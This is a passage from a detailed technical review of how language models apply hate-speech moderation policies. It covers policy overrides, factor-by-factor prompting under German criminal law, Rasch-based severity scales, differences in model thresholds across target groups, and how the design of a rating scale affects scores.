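So the models followed the policy more often than the reported rates suggest, though Llama still kept almost a third of the verdicts that the permissive policy should have reversed. The models also changed verdicts that the policy gave them no reason to change. Under the permissive policy, Mistral allowed 82 of the 149 hateful tweets it had originally removed, and Llama allowed 34 of 146. Under the restrictive policy, each model removed 37 harmless tweets that it had originally allowed. The override success rate includes all of these changes as successes.

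However, the answer key is rough. A tweet can be hateful without dehumanising anybody, so Mistral may have been right to allow some of those 82. The no-policy prompt printed in the paper also asks the model to review a "health claim", even for the tweets. The second half of the study covered medical misinformation, and unless the "health claim" wording is only a mistake in the write-up, it may have distorted the original verdicts.

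Barreto and colleagues also trained the models further on 1,500 examples labeled to match the new policy. Under the restrictive policy, Llama's verdicts matched the key on 116 of the 127 tweets after this training, up from 86 before. Its override success rate fell from 48% to 21%, which they describe as a substantial worsening, but almost all of the fall comes from the model wrongly removing fewer harmless tweets (5, down from 37).

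### Replacing the definition or adding a clause

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) sampled 1,000 posts from each of five data sets of hateful, offensive or toxic language and had nine models classify them using definitions that belonged to other data sets. The share of posts that the models flagged fell by 7 and 12 percentage points under the two narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group, and rose by up to 13 points under most of the broader ones. The models therefore responded to the definition, and in the right direction. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so an operator can't rely on it to detect a wrong definition in the prompt.

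The correct definition raised average accuracy only slightly, from 80.3% without a definition to 82.0%. When the models received definitions, examples or both, they corrected 34.8% of the errors they had made without them. They corrected 20.8% of the errors they had made with more than 90% confidence.

Casanova and colleagues scored every run against the data set's original labels, so a model that followed a substitute definition perfectly would have scored lower for doing so. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the model changed its classification of the right posts. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) has the same problem with a generic definition of hate speech. Adding the definition changed the models' macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, by between −8.3 and +23.6 points. The paper leaves these results out of its main analysis because nobody had labelled the posts under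 that definition.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, built definitions from standard clauses and tested them on three small models. One clause exempted attacks on a person's personality, ideas or opinions. When they added it to a definition that already mentioned implicit hate, Mistral's error rate fell from 28% to 26% on misleading but harmless test sentences, but rose from 20% or less to 24% on two groups of difficult hateful sentences. The exception seems to have made the model more lenient in general, even toward hate speech it wasn't meant to cover. A tester who adds an exception to a prompt should therefore rerun the whole test set.

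### When the policy changes

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies with expert labels for the same posts under an old and a new policy. It uses 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network RedNote. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk for hostility between men and women. A policy revision that involved detailed exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

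With the policy in its prompt, a model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family had an average recall of about 50% across the four levels before the revision and 46% after it. Precision was almost the same. The model was weak under both policies, and the averages include posts whose labels never changed, so they don't measure how many of the affected verdicts the model corrected.

Outdated examples seem to make this worse. After the revision, the model's recall for medium-risk posts fell from 63% to 47% when it could also draw on past cases with their old labels, and from 53% to 44% without examples. Lu and colleagues are promoting a rival system that relabels its stored cases, so they had little reason to find the best prompt for the ordinary model. Even so, an operator who changes a rule should also relabel the examples in the prompt.

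The rule's wording may also need work. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, attributes most disagreements between the models to different readings of the same policy rather than random variation. These disagreements can reveal gaps in the rule, as disagreements between human experts can.

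## Separate questions for each factor or one overall verdict

After settling the wording of a rule, an operator must decide how many questions to ask the model about each post. The simplest design is to ask for one overall verdict, without asking about each factor separately.

A second design is to list the factors in one prompt and instruct the model to work through them before giving its verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a template. The prompt contains the post, account details such as the follower count, and a few of the account's recent posts. The model evaluates each policy in turn, returning true or false for each, along with a final assessment.

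The third design is factor-by-factor prompting. The model answers a separate question about each factor, and ordinary software combines the answers into a verdict by a fixed rule. This keeps the verdict consistent with the model's findings, whereas under the second design a model can find that a post attacks no protected group and still call it incitement.

Zufall and colleagues found that separate questions helped laypeople label posts more consistently. For models, one study found a very large gain in precision, but a broader comparison found that separate questions hurt more often than they helped. Much of the difference between these results probably depends on how badly a model over-flags to begin with.

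### The elements of section 130(1)

Von Cossel tested all three designs on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which makes incitement to hatred punishable by three months to five years in prison. The variant he uses as his example has three required elements, two of which a post can meet in more than one way:

| Required element | A post meets it by |
|---|---|
| Attack | inciting hatred, or calling for violent or arbitrary measures |
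| Public peace | doing so in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace |
| Protected target | attacking a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or a section of the population, or a person for belonging to either |

His method, Rulemapping, turns the provision into a tree with yes-or-no questions at the ends of its branches. The model answers each question, and software combines the answers, joining alternatives with "or" and required elements with "and".

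The post calling for Germans to be wiped out, mentioned earlier, shows how the tree works. It describes "German potatoes", a derogatory name for ethnic Germans, as a subhuman race. The call for violence meets the attack element. Germans count as a protected target both as a national group and, at roughly 90% of the country's residents, as a section of the population. But the post doesn't meet the public peace element, and that alone clears it. On von Cossel's reading, this element requires a realistic threat of exclusion, which a majority doesn't face.

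A model could hardly work that out from the words of the statute, so Rulemapping attaches a short note to each question, which a legal researcher compiles from commentaries and court decisions. The tree also shows where people disagree. A lawyer who thinks the post is punishable can point to the public-peace answer as the one they dispute, and if a court later agrees, the operator only has to rewrite the note for that question.

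### Results for six models

Von Cossel used the German data set that Zufall and colleagues built and scored the models mainly on the 868 posts where both laypeople agreed. The bare prompt named section 130(1) without quoting it and asked for "y" or "n". The second prompt quoted the law, defined each element, explained how the elements combine, and told the model to examine them in order, as a German legal opinion does. The third design used a slightly more detailed version of the tree. All six models date from 2024 or 2025. The table gives precision first, then recall.

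| Model | Bare prompt | Factors listed | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

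These scores imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were violations. With the bare prompt, Mistral Large caught about 71 of them and wrongly flagged around 130 permitted posts. Listing the factors cut the wrong flags to just under 60, but the model then caught only 55 violations. With a separate question for each factor, it again caught about 71 and wrongly flagged about 12.

Listing the factors did little for most of the other models and lowered precision for two of them. *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) tested both direct and split-up classification on the same statute and also found that extra context in the prompt could make results worse.

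Models wrongly flagged some posts because they applied the wrong part of the law. The task covered only section 130(1), but under the first two designs most models also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which is an offence under section 130(3), sometimes just for mentioning it. These flags are errors in a test of whether a model applies the standard it was given, though an operator looking for anything illegal might welcome some of them.

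Asking a separate question for each factor raised precision for all six models but lowered recall for five. GPT-5 mini caught only about 11 of the 80 violations, and its F1 score fell from 0.49 with the bare prompt to 0.23. A single wrong no on a required element clears the post, so a model that answers yes only on strong evidence will clear nearly everything. DeepSeek V3 flagged too many posts, and more than half of its flags were still wrong. Because results differ by model even under the fixed rule, an operator who switches models has to run the whole test again.

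Posts on which two laypeople agree are probably also easier than average. On 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, every model's precision with separate questions was lower than in the table. GPT-4o caught 8 of the 9 violations with 5 wrong flags, compared with all 9 violations and 22 wrong flags when it was given a list of the factors. GPT-5 mini flagged only one post, which was not a violation. With only nine violations, one changed answer moves recall by 11 percentage points, so this subset supports the general finding that separate questions reduce wrong flags but is too small to rank the models.

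### What produced the gain

The improvement can't be attributed to the fixed rule alone, because the Rulemapping prompts also differed from the bare prompt in their legal notes, separate questions and tuning.

The notes can't explain the gain alone. Von Cossel gave the second design the same statutory context, and its precision never exceeded 0.49.

Tuning might explain part of the gap. The researcher who drew up the tree had not previously specialised in section 130. They spent about three hours building it and another four to five refining it on roughly 50 pilot cases from outside the test set. Von Cossel reports no such refinement of the other two prompts. The bare prompt might have closed some of the gap if someone had spent five hours looking at what it wrongly flagged and adding instructions to prevent those errors.

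The study also can't separate the effect of asking one question at a time from the effect of the fixed rule. That would take a fourth condition in which the model goes through all the elements in one reply and software applies the rule to its findings to reach a verdict. The second prompt already makes the model examine each element, so anyone who repeats the experiment would only need to extract those findings and apply the rule.

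The reference labels probably also give the third design an advantage, because they too were made by combining separate answers (15 per post) under a fixed rule. Lawyers who gave overall verdicts might have agreed with Rulemapping less. It is also unclear why von Cossel's scores imply about 80 violations when the full data set has only 39 punishable posts. He may have combined the laypeople's answers under a broader rule, such as one that covers attacks on refugees.

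Von Cossel is affiliated with a Max Planck Institute and with the Rulemapping Group, the Berlin firm behind the method, and he ran the experiments on proprietary software. He has published the models' verdicts, so others can check the scoring. But the verdicts don't show how much effort went into the rival prompts, which is where an interest in the outcome would matter most. An independent team should repeat the comparison before an operator relies on a precision of 0.86.

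### The arithmetic of combining factors

GPT-5 mini's collapse is an extreme case of what happens to every model under an "and" rule. Suppose a standard has six required factors, as the Rabat threshold test does when read strictly, and a model judges each one correctly 95% of the time. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so a mistake on one factor doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

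| Post | Chance that the model finds all six factors met |
|---|---|
| Meets all six factors | 0.95⁶ = 74% |
| Fails one factor | 0.05 × 0.95⁵ = 3.9% |
| Fails two factors | 0.05² × 0.95⁴ = 0.2% |

The model judges 95% of factors correctly but still misses about a quarter of true violations. To catch 90% of them, it would have to judge each factor correctly 98.3% of the time. But it wrongly flags few posts, because to flag a post that fails one of the six factors, it must misjudge that factor and judge the other five correctly.

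Poor accuracy on one factor can sharply reduce the share of violations a model catches. With five factors at 98% and the sixth at 70%, the model would catch 63% of violations, and perfect accuracy on the five easier factors would raise that only to 70%.

Flagging a post when at least five of the six answers are yes would raise recall from 74% to 97%, but it would also flag 78% of the posts that actually fail only one factor. This changes the standard, because a post that meets five factors now counts as a violation. An operator who believes the Rabat factors should be weighed against each other might accept this change, but should state it in the rule and base the reference labels on the revised rule.

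A better remedy is to make each answer more reliable. Von Cossel suggests taking a majority vote among several models on each question. If three models were each right 95% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 99.3% of the time and would answer all six questions correctly for 96% of violations. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

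Errors on different factors aren't independent either. A model that takes a joke seriously may get intent, content and likelihood wrong together. When mistakes cluster on the same posts, fewer violations contain a mistake, so the model catches more than 74% of violations. If every mistake fell on the same 5% of posts, it would catch 95%.

"Or" rules shift errors in the opposite direction, toward wrongly flagged posts, because each alternative gives the model another chance to answer yes by mistake. The simplified tree for section 130(1) has three questions about the target. If the model answers each question with 95% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 13% of posts that meet the attack and public-peace elements but have no protected target. It would wrongly flag about 5% of posts that fail only the single question about public peace. A tester can calculate these rates before running any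 model and use them to identify which questions need the most careful notes.

### Ten questions and a learned rule

The rule for combining the answers to separate questions can be learned from data instead of written by a lawyer. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) asked ten yes-or-no questions about each post and trained a small decision tree on labelled data to turn the answers into a verdict. They didn't use a fixed rule because each data set follows its own, often unwritten, definition of hate speech, and a single rule would fit many of them poorly.

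The questions cover a protected target, a hostile tone, slurs, dehumanisation, scapegoating, calls for discrimination, threats or wishes of harm, incitement to violence, whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it, and whether members of the group would reasonably feel attacked. The model gets each question in a separate call, with a short explanation and a few examples, so that a shocking answer to one can't influence the others. None of the questions covers the speaker's standing or the size of the audience. The last question concerns how the target group would feel, not how likely an audience is to act.

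Girón and colleagues compared this checklist with a direct yes-or-no question on eight models and five English data sets. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The checklist did better in 37 of the 40 comparisons. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. It did slightly worse in the other three comparisons, two with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and one with a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

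But the checklist came with explanations and examples for every question, and it used a decision tree trained on thousands of labelled posts, though none from the data set under test. The direct question had no explanations, examples or training. Some of the gain could therefore come from the examples or the training. AUC also measures only how well a method ranks posts, so these results don't show how many violations the checklist would catch at any particular cut-off, or how many permitted posts it would remove.

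A fairer comparison is with models trained directly on the same labelled posts. These models almost always outperformed the checklist on the data set they were trained on. On other data sets, the checklist had the higher average AUC in only 8 of 24 comparisons.

The learned trees relied mainly on dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement, and made little use of the question about a protected target. Girón and colleagues suggest that the target question is redundant, since a post that dehumanises a group must have a target. Skipping the question may be good enough for reproducing a data set's labels. But a legal standard requires a protected target, so a tree that can reach "hate speech" without checking for one does not follow that standard.

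Their worked examples also show how separate answers help a reviewer. One post sneers at "lunatics" who "screech anti-police rhetoric" and asks whom they would want nearby if armed Muslims attacked a pride parade. The model answered yes to the slur question, partly because of the word "lunatics", and the tree classified the post as hate speech. The data set's label was "not hateful". Girón and colleagues agree with the tree's verdict, but "lunatics" is not a slur against any protected group, so the first step looks wrong. A reviewer can see this only because the answer to each question was recorded.

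The verdict at the end of the path was also far from certain. Its score of 0.57 is the share of hateful posts among the training posts that had reached the same point. An operator who showed users only the chain of reasons would make the verdict seem more certain than it was.

### The same policy with and without separate questions

*To Jev or Not?* makes a cleaner comparison, because both versions of its prompt contain the same definition, rule for combining the factors and description of each factor. They differ only in whether the model gives the verdict itself or answers the separate questions. The ten models include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and several small "decision models", which pick one answer from a list. The paper's Jev is a decision model.

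For two of the data sets, HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech (comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter), a text is hateful if it targets people for belonging to a group or for some innate characteristic and is also abusive. HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences, adds that the abuse must concern the same target. The rule for Dynamic, a set of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, also requires intent and has a separate route for praise of hateful organisations. This table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, when six of the models switched from a direct verdict to separate questions:

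| Model | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | +0.2 | −5.7 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.7 | −6.4 | −5.6 | −2.4 |
| Jev | +1.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Laya | −12.1 | +3.7 | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| Decider | −3.3 | −9.3 | +2.8 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (2 billion parameters) | +5.6 | +35.8 | +4.0 | −7.2 |

Across ten models and the first three data sets, separate questions produced a statistically significant gain in 6 of 30 comparisons and a significant loss in 11. On HateCheck, they produced three significant losses and no gains. Neither OpenAI model gained significantly on any data set.

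The largest gain on any dataset was for the small Qwen model on Measuring Hate Speech, which started from a very poor baseline. When asked directly, the model labeled almost every comment hateful. Asking separate questions corrected 1,255 wrong flags, nearly always because the model labeled the comment abusive but not targeted at anyone for an innate characteristic. Five of the six significant gains came mainly from fewer wrong flags.

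The small models' losses come mostly from the "and" rule, under which one wrong "no" is enough to miss a hateful post. Laya's recall on Dynamic fell from 0.55 to 0.28, most often because it answered that a hateful text wasn't intentional. Decider's recall on HateCheck fell from 0.76 to 0.17. The OpenAI models instead flagged more posts on the first three data sets, with higher recall and lower precision. They seem to answer yes to "targets a group" and "is abusive" more readily than to "is hate speech".

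This helps explain the Rulemapping result. Section 130(1) is a narrow criminal standard, and with the bare prompt all six of von Cossel's models flagged far too much. Extra conditions that a post must meet help most when a model flags too much. They help less when a model already applies a broad definition fairly well, and each one is another chance to make a mistake.

If separate questions mainly make a model flag less, adjusting the score cut-off for a single verdict may have the same effect with less computation. *To Jev or Not?* tests this with three models that give a score along with their verdict. It replaces a cut-off of 0.5 with the one that gave the best macro-F1 on 200 labelled texts. Across nine combinations of model and data set, separate questions did significantly better than the adjusted cut-off in one and significantly worse in three, and the other five results were inconclusive.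 Von Cossel's study had no such control. He could also have used his 50 pilot cases to choose a cut-off for the direct verdict, though the choice would have been rough because few of the cases were violations.

The OpenAI models answered all the questions in a single reply, with reasoning mode switched off, and software then applied the rule. Their results are therefore better evidence about the fixed rule than about asking one question at a time, and they might improve with reasoning switched on. Nobody labeled the separate factors in these data sets, so when a verdict changed, it was often impossible to tell which answer was wrong.

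Where finer questions did have labels, accuracy varied widely. All six configurations of decision models scored above 0.92 in macro-F1 at naming the group a HateCheck sentence refers to, but none scored above 0.54 at telling threats, dehumanisation and other forms of attack apart in Dynamic. The two tasks' categories differ in number and frequency, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model may not judge every factor equally well.

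### Choosing a design

An overall verdict is a reasonable first choice for a standard with a broad definition, especially if the operator has a few hundred labelled posts to choose a cut-off with. It also suits screening, where people or a second system will check whatever the model flags. With the bare prompt, o1 caught every violation in the German data while flagging about 235 of the 868 posts. Von Cossel proposes using a prompt like that as a filter and asking the separate questions only about the posts it flags. In his data, almost three-quarters of the posts would then skip the separate questions. The filter would need very high recall, though, because any violation it missed would never reach the second stage.

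A single prompt that lists the factors is useful when a reviewer wants reasons but the operator can't afford a separate call for each question. On HateCheck, answering all the questions in one reply added only about 7% to the cost for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, while Girón and colleagues' checklist needs ten calls per post. With a single prompt, it is safer for software to compute the verdict from the model's findings on each factor, and for a person to review the post if the model's own verdict contradicts those findings.

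Separate questions make most sense for a narrow standard whose elements are all required, when wrong removals do serious harm and someone must be able to explain which element decided the case. Expert labels for each factor are especially useful here, because without them an operator can see a drop in recall like GPT-5 mini's but can't tell which question caused it. A learned rule is better suited to imitating a platform's past decisions than to applying a law, unless the operator forces it to check every required element.

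Rulemapping lets software, rather than a language model, answer any question that existing records can settle, such as whether a time limit has passed. For the Rabat threshold test, a platform could take the size of the audience from its view counts, if someone has first decided how large an audience must be. The model would then judge five factors instead of six. At 95% accuracy on each, the share of violations correctly found to meet all six would rise from 74% to 77%.

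## Rating severity on a scale

A rule against attacks on immigrants may cover both a post that calls them lazy and a post that tells readers to shoot them. A model that answers only yes or no gives both posts the same label, so the operator can't tell from the labels which to deal with first. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* that a yes-or-no label supports only two responses, while a continuous score allows several cut-offs with a different response at each. A platform could stop recommending posts above one cut-off, remove posts above a second and report posts above a third to the police. It could also send posts near a cut-off to human moderators. If the platform later moves a cut-off, it can apply the new one to the old scores, which it couldn't do with yes-or-no labels.

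Severity here means how extreme the wording is, not how likely the post is to lead to harm. A call for killing therefore scores high even if nobody reads it.

### Two scales of severity

The Social Science Research Council published Babak Bahador's six-level scale in *Classifying and Identifying the Intensity of Hate Speech* (2020). The scale separates what a speaker claims about a group from what the speaker proposes to do about it.

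| Level | Claim about the group | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disagreement | Its beliefs are wrong | Change its members' minds |
| 2. Negative actions | It did something bad but not violent, such as stealing | Protest against it or vote it out |
| 3. Negative character | Its members are stupid, lazy or dishonest | None |
| 4. Dehumanising or demonising | Its members are rats, germs or monsters | None |
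| 5. Violence | Its members commit non-lethal violence | Assault them |
| 6. Death | Its members are killers | Kill them |

Bahador includes disagreement on the scale because it can set up an "us" against a "them", and he wants to notice that early. He sees nothing wrong with disagreement in itself, and he warns in the SSRC article that people in power could misuse this kind of monitoring to limit legitimate dissent.

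The scale is better suited to tracking hostility in a society than to deciding which posts to remove. A survivor who describes another group as the killers of her family would score 6, the same as a man who tells his followers to kill that group. An operator who uses the scale for moderation should score the two columns separately and base removals at levels 5 and 6 on the action a post proposes.

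Kennedy and colleagues built the Measuring Hate Speech instrument, which scores a comment using ten questions, or "items". Most items offer five answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About 10,000 American crowd workers used the instrument to label the 50,000 comments in the data set of the same name. Kennedy and colleagues then estimated each item's difficulty, which is how hateful a comment has to be before people choose the more hateful answers.

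| Item | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 |
| Disrespect | −2.26 |
| Attacks the group (or defends it) | −1.10 |
| Insults the group | −0.94 |
| Calls the group inferior (or superior) | −0.51 |
| Dehumanises the group | 0.61 |
| Humiliates the group | 0.63 |
| Is hate speech overall | 0.86 |
| Calls for violence against the group | 2.22 |
| Calls for killing a large part of the group | 3.11 |

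This order is roughly what one would expect, and Kennedy and colleagues count it as evidence that the instrument works. But the scores don't clearly separate all the levels. Kennedy and colleagues had sorted a reference set of comments by hand into levels from supportive speech up to genocide, and each comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. Comments at the "hostility" and "dehumanization" levels got almost the same average score, as did comments at the "violence" and "genocide" levels, so Kennedy and colleagues suggest merging each pair.

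The ten items cover only one of the six Rabat factors, content and form. A high score therefore provides at most one of the findings that the Rabat threshold test requires.

### How the Rasch model produces a score

Some people call almost anything insulting and others hardly ever do, so a comment's average rating depends on who happened to rate it. The many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, estimates the severity of the comment and the habits of the rater separately. Its equation is

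log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares two neighbouring answers, for example "agree" (k) and "neither" (k − 1). pₖ is the probability that the rater chooses the more hateful of the two, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the less hateful one. If the two are equally likely, the logarithm of their ratio is 0. Each additional unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. The right side has four terms:

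- θ is the severity of the comment. A higher value makes the more hateful answer more likely.
- δ is the difficulty of the item, as in the table above.
- α is the rater threshold, which is how hateful a comment must be before this rater moves to a higher answer. Writers on Rasch models call it the rater's "severity".
- τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the answer below it.

An item with only two answers has a single step, so τ can be set to 0. If a comment has a severity of 1.5 and a rater has a threshold of 0, the right side for the dehumanisation item is 1.5 − 0.61 = 0.89, which gives a 71% chance of a yes. For the genocide item, it is 1.5 − 3.11 = −1.61, which gives a 17% chance. For the same comment, a rater with a threshold of 1 would have a 47% chance of answering yes on the dehumanisation item.

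The model can determine whether a high rating reflects a hateful comment or an easily offended worker only if workers rate some of the same comments. Each worker rated 26 comments, including six from the shared reference set, and each of the other comments went to four workers. If a worker rates the same comments higher than everyone else does, the model assigns that worker a low threshold and corrects their other ratings accordingly.

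Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters don't need to agree, because two consistent people with different thresholds should give different answers, and their statistical model adjusts for the difference. This approach suits labels that record personal views. When labels are meant to follow a rule, a low threshold may mean that the rater misread the rule, and the adjustment would hide the mistake. The scale's values come from American crowd workers' survey answers, and no court or platform has endorsed them as a legal threshold.

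Under a Rasch model, if the same raters answer the same items, a comment's score depends only on the total of their answers. A later version of the answer coding allows 21 points, with up to four each for sentiment and disrespect but only one each for violence and genocide. A hostile comment that never mentions violence can therefore reach 19 points, while a politely worded call for mass killing gains only two from the violence and genocide items. Most raters would presumably also call it disrespectful and hostile, and Kennedy and colleagues found that all ten items rise together to some degree. But if a rule puts every call for killing in the worst category, the operator should also check the answers to those two items.

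### Nine models on the same instrument

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gave the ten items to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the older Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). Each model answered all the items about a comment in a single reply. The models rated one set of 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, and another of 5,990 comments for which at least three-quarters of the human raters had agreed on the target.

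Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the models' answers alone and compared it with the scale built from human answers. The two scales put the 5,990 comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence that the models can tell mild comments from extreme ones, but weaker evidence about comments near a cut-off, because the comments range from friendly remarks to calls for killing, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. The corpus is also public, so the models may have seen some of the human ratings in training.

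A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a model rates everything too high. To check for that, Sachdeva and Boudol kept the human severity scores and item difficulties fixed and estimated only the models' thresholds and answer steps. All nine models had a lower threshold than the median person, so they more readily chose answers indicating hate. The thresholds ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama. On a two-answer item where a rater with a threshold of 0 would say yes half the time, GPT-5.4 would say yes about 54% of the time and Llama about 78%.

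Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, closer to people's. The correlation was 0.52, so capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and models from the same company sometimes differed a lot.

### Different thresholds for different questions

The models' thresholds changed from question to question, so an operator can't correct for them by raising the cut-off, as they could if a threshold were equally low on every question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term to the equation for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine models applied the overall hate speech label more freely than their general thresholds predicted, but they were mostly more sparing than predicted on dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

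In one comment, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called this dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models (22%). Another comment described violence against disabled people. Around 88% of both people and models said it called for violence, but 75% of people said it called for mass killing, compared with only one of the nine models.

Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the severe items more literally and apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of a protected group. They suspect safety training is the cause but didn't test this. The literal reading isn't necessarily a mistake, because the genocide item is about "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", and a comment can call for violence without calling for that. A criminal court might well prefer the models' answer to the crowd's. The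 broad use of the "hate speech" label is harder to defend, because the prompt defined hate speech as hostile and malicious language aimed at people for their innate characteristics.

The question an operator chooses changes which errors to expect. A cut-off on the overall label will tend to flag too many comments, while a rule that requires a yes on violence or dehumanisation will miss comments that most people would flag.

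Agreement between models can hide these differences. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for several raters, among people and among the nine models. The last column gives the average kappa between a model and the median human answer, weighted to penalise near misses less than large ones.

| Item | Among people | Among models | Model and median person |
|---|---|---|---|
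| Disrespect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech overall | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten items. Of all ten items, the overall hate speech label had the second-highest agreement among models but the lowest agreement between the models and the median person. If an operator polls several models and they all give the same answer, that agreement may only reflect a tendency the models share.

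### Answers the models skip

On an item with five answers, the τ values should rise from step to step. It should take a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". When two neighbouring values are in the wrong order, the answer between them is not the most likely one at any level of severity.

The models' values rose in order for sentiment, disrespect, humiliation and attack. Insult and status each had one step out of order, and the values for dehumanisation, violence and genocide showed no general order. A difference between "disagree" and "neither" on the violence item may therefore indicate little about how violent the comment is, even though the models agreed with one another fairly well on that item.

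Human raters had a similar problem with the corpus's genocide item, where the five answers had already been merged into two because raters didn't use them consistently. Merging answers is the usual remedy, and on the most extreme items, yes or no may be the finest distinction that people or models can make.

### Differences between target groups

Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated whether each model's threshold changed with the group that a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a lower one for comments about Jews. Thresholds were generally higher for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds than expected, while the less capable ones had lower thresholds. Llama's and Grok 4.1's thresholds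 varied most by group.

This analysis treats the human-based scores as correct. If American crowd workers underrated hostility towards Muslims, a model that rated it accurately would look oversensitive. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant. The results still show that a single cut-off won't correspond to the same human-rated severity for every group. An operator would need expert labels to learn whether the human ratings or the model's were wrong.

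### Reversing the questions

The original prompt began with eight questions that ran from sentiment to genocide. In a second run on the 70 reference comments, Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of those eight and kept the last two questions, on attacking or defending the group and on hate speech overall, at the end. Most models then chose hateful answers less readily. The change was significant for Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3, the four models with the lowest scores on a general capability index.

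GPT-OSS 120B changed most when the questions were reversed, with an odds ratio of 1.84. Reversing the order divides its odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers by 1.84, so a 50% chance would fall to about 35%. For MiniMax M2.5, with a ratio of 1.31, the same chance would fall to about 43%. The reversed prompt also left out an example from the dehumanisation question, so the order may not explain the whole change on that question.

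Asking each question in a separate prompt removes the order problem, but it can also move a model's threshold. Six models' thresholds moved by 0.18 or less. MiniMax M2.5's fell by 0.63, which multiplies the odds of a higher answer by almost 1.9. That is as large as the biggest effect of reversing the questions, so an operator who switches from one prompt to ten has to choose the cut-offs again.

### Changing the numbers on the scale

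An operator can also ask for a single number instead of ten answers. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested how much that number depends on the scale in the prompt. They used 16 scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, some with decimals and some with negative numbers. Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored 5,000 online comments for toxicity, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 1,700 news sentences for political leaning.

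Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range equally into low, middle and high categories. They then compared scales that differed in only one respect. On average, scores moved by about 0.10, and about 20% of texts changed category. Toxicity, the task closest to rating hate speech, was the least stable.

| Task | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 29% to 40% |
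| Political leaning | 13% to 15% |
| Sentiment | 8% to 10% |

Negative numbers had the largest effect on toxicity ratings. On scales that allowed decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the high category when the scale was centred on 0, and 12% to 22% when it had no negative numbers. The prompt told the models to give the lowest score to a comment with no toxicity, but they seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic". On a scale from −5 to +5, a mildly toxic comment might get +2, which converts to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls in the top third. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same level of toxicity would get 4, which converts to 0.4 and falls in the middle third. Jo and colleagues recommend starting such a scale at the point where the quality is absent and avoiding negative numbers.

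Adding a detailed rubric for insults, threats, profanity and other kinds of toxicity to the prompt left the scores about as unstable as they were without it. More reasoning helped a little in the three open models that Jo and colleagues tested at several reasoning settings. The share of texts that changed category when the scale gained or lost negative numbers was 2.6 percentage points lower at the highest setting than at the lowest.

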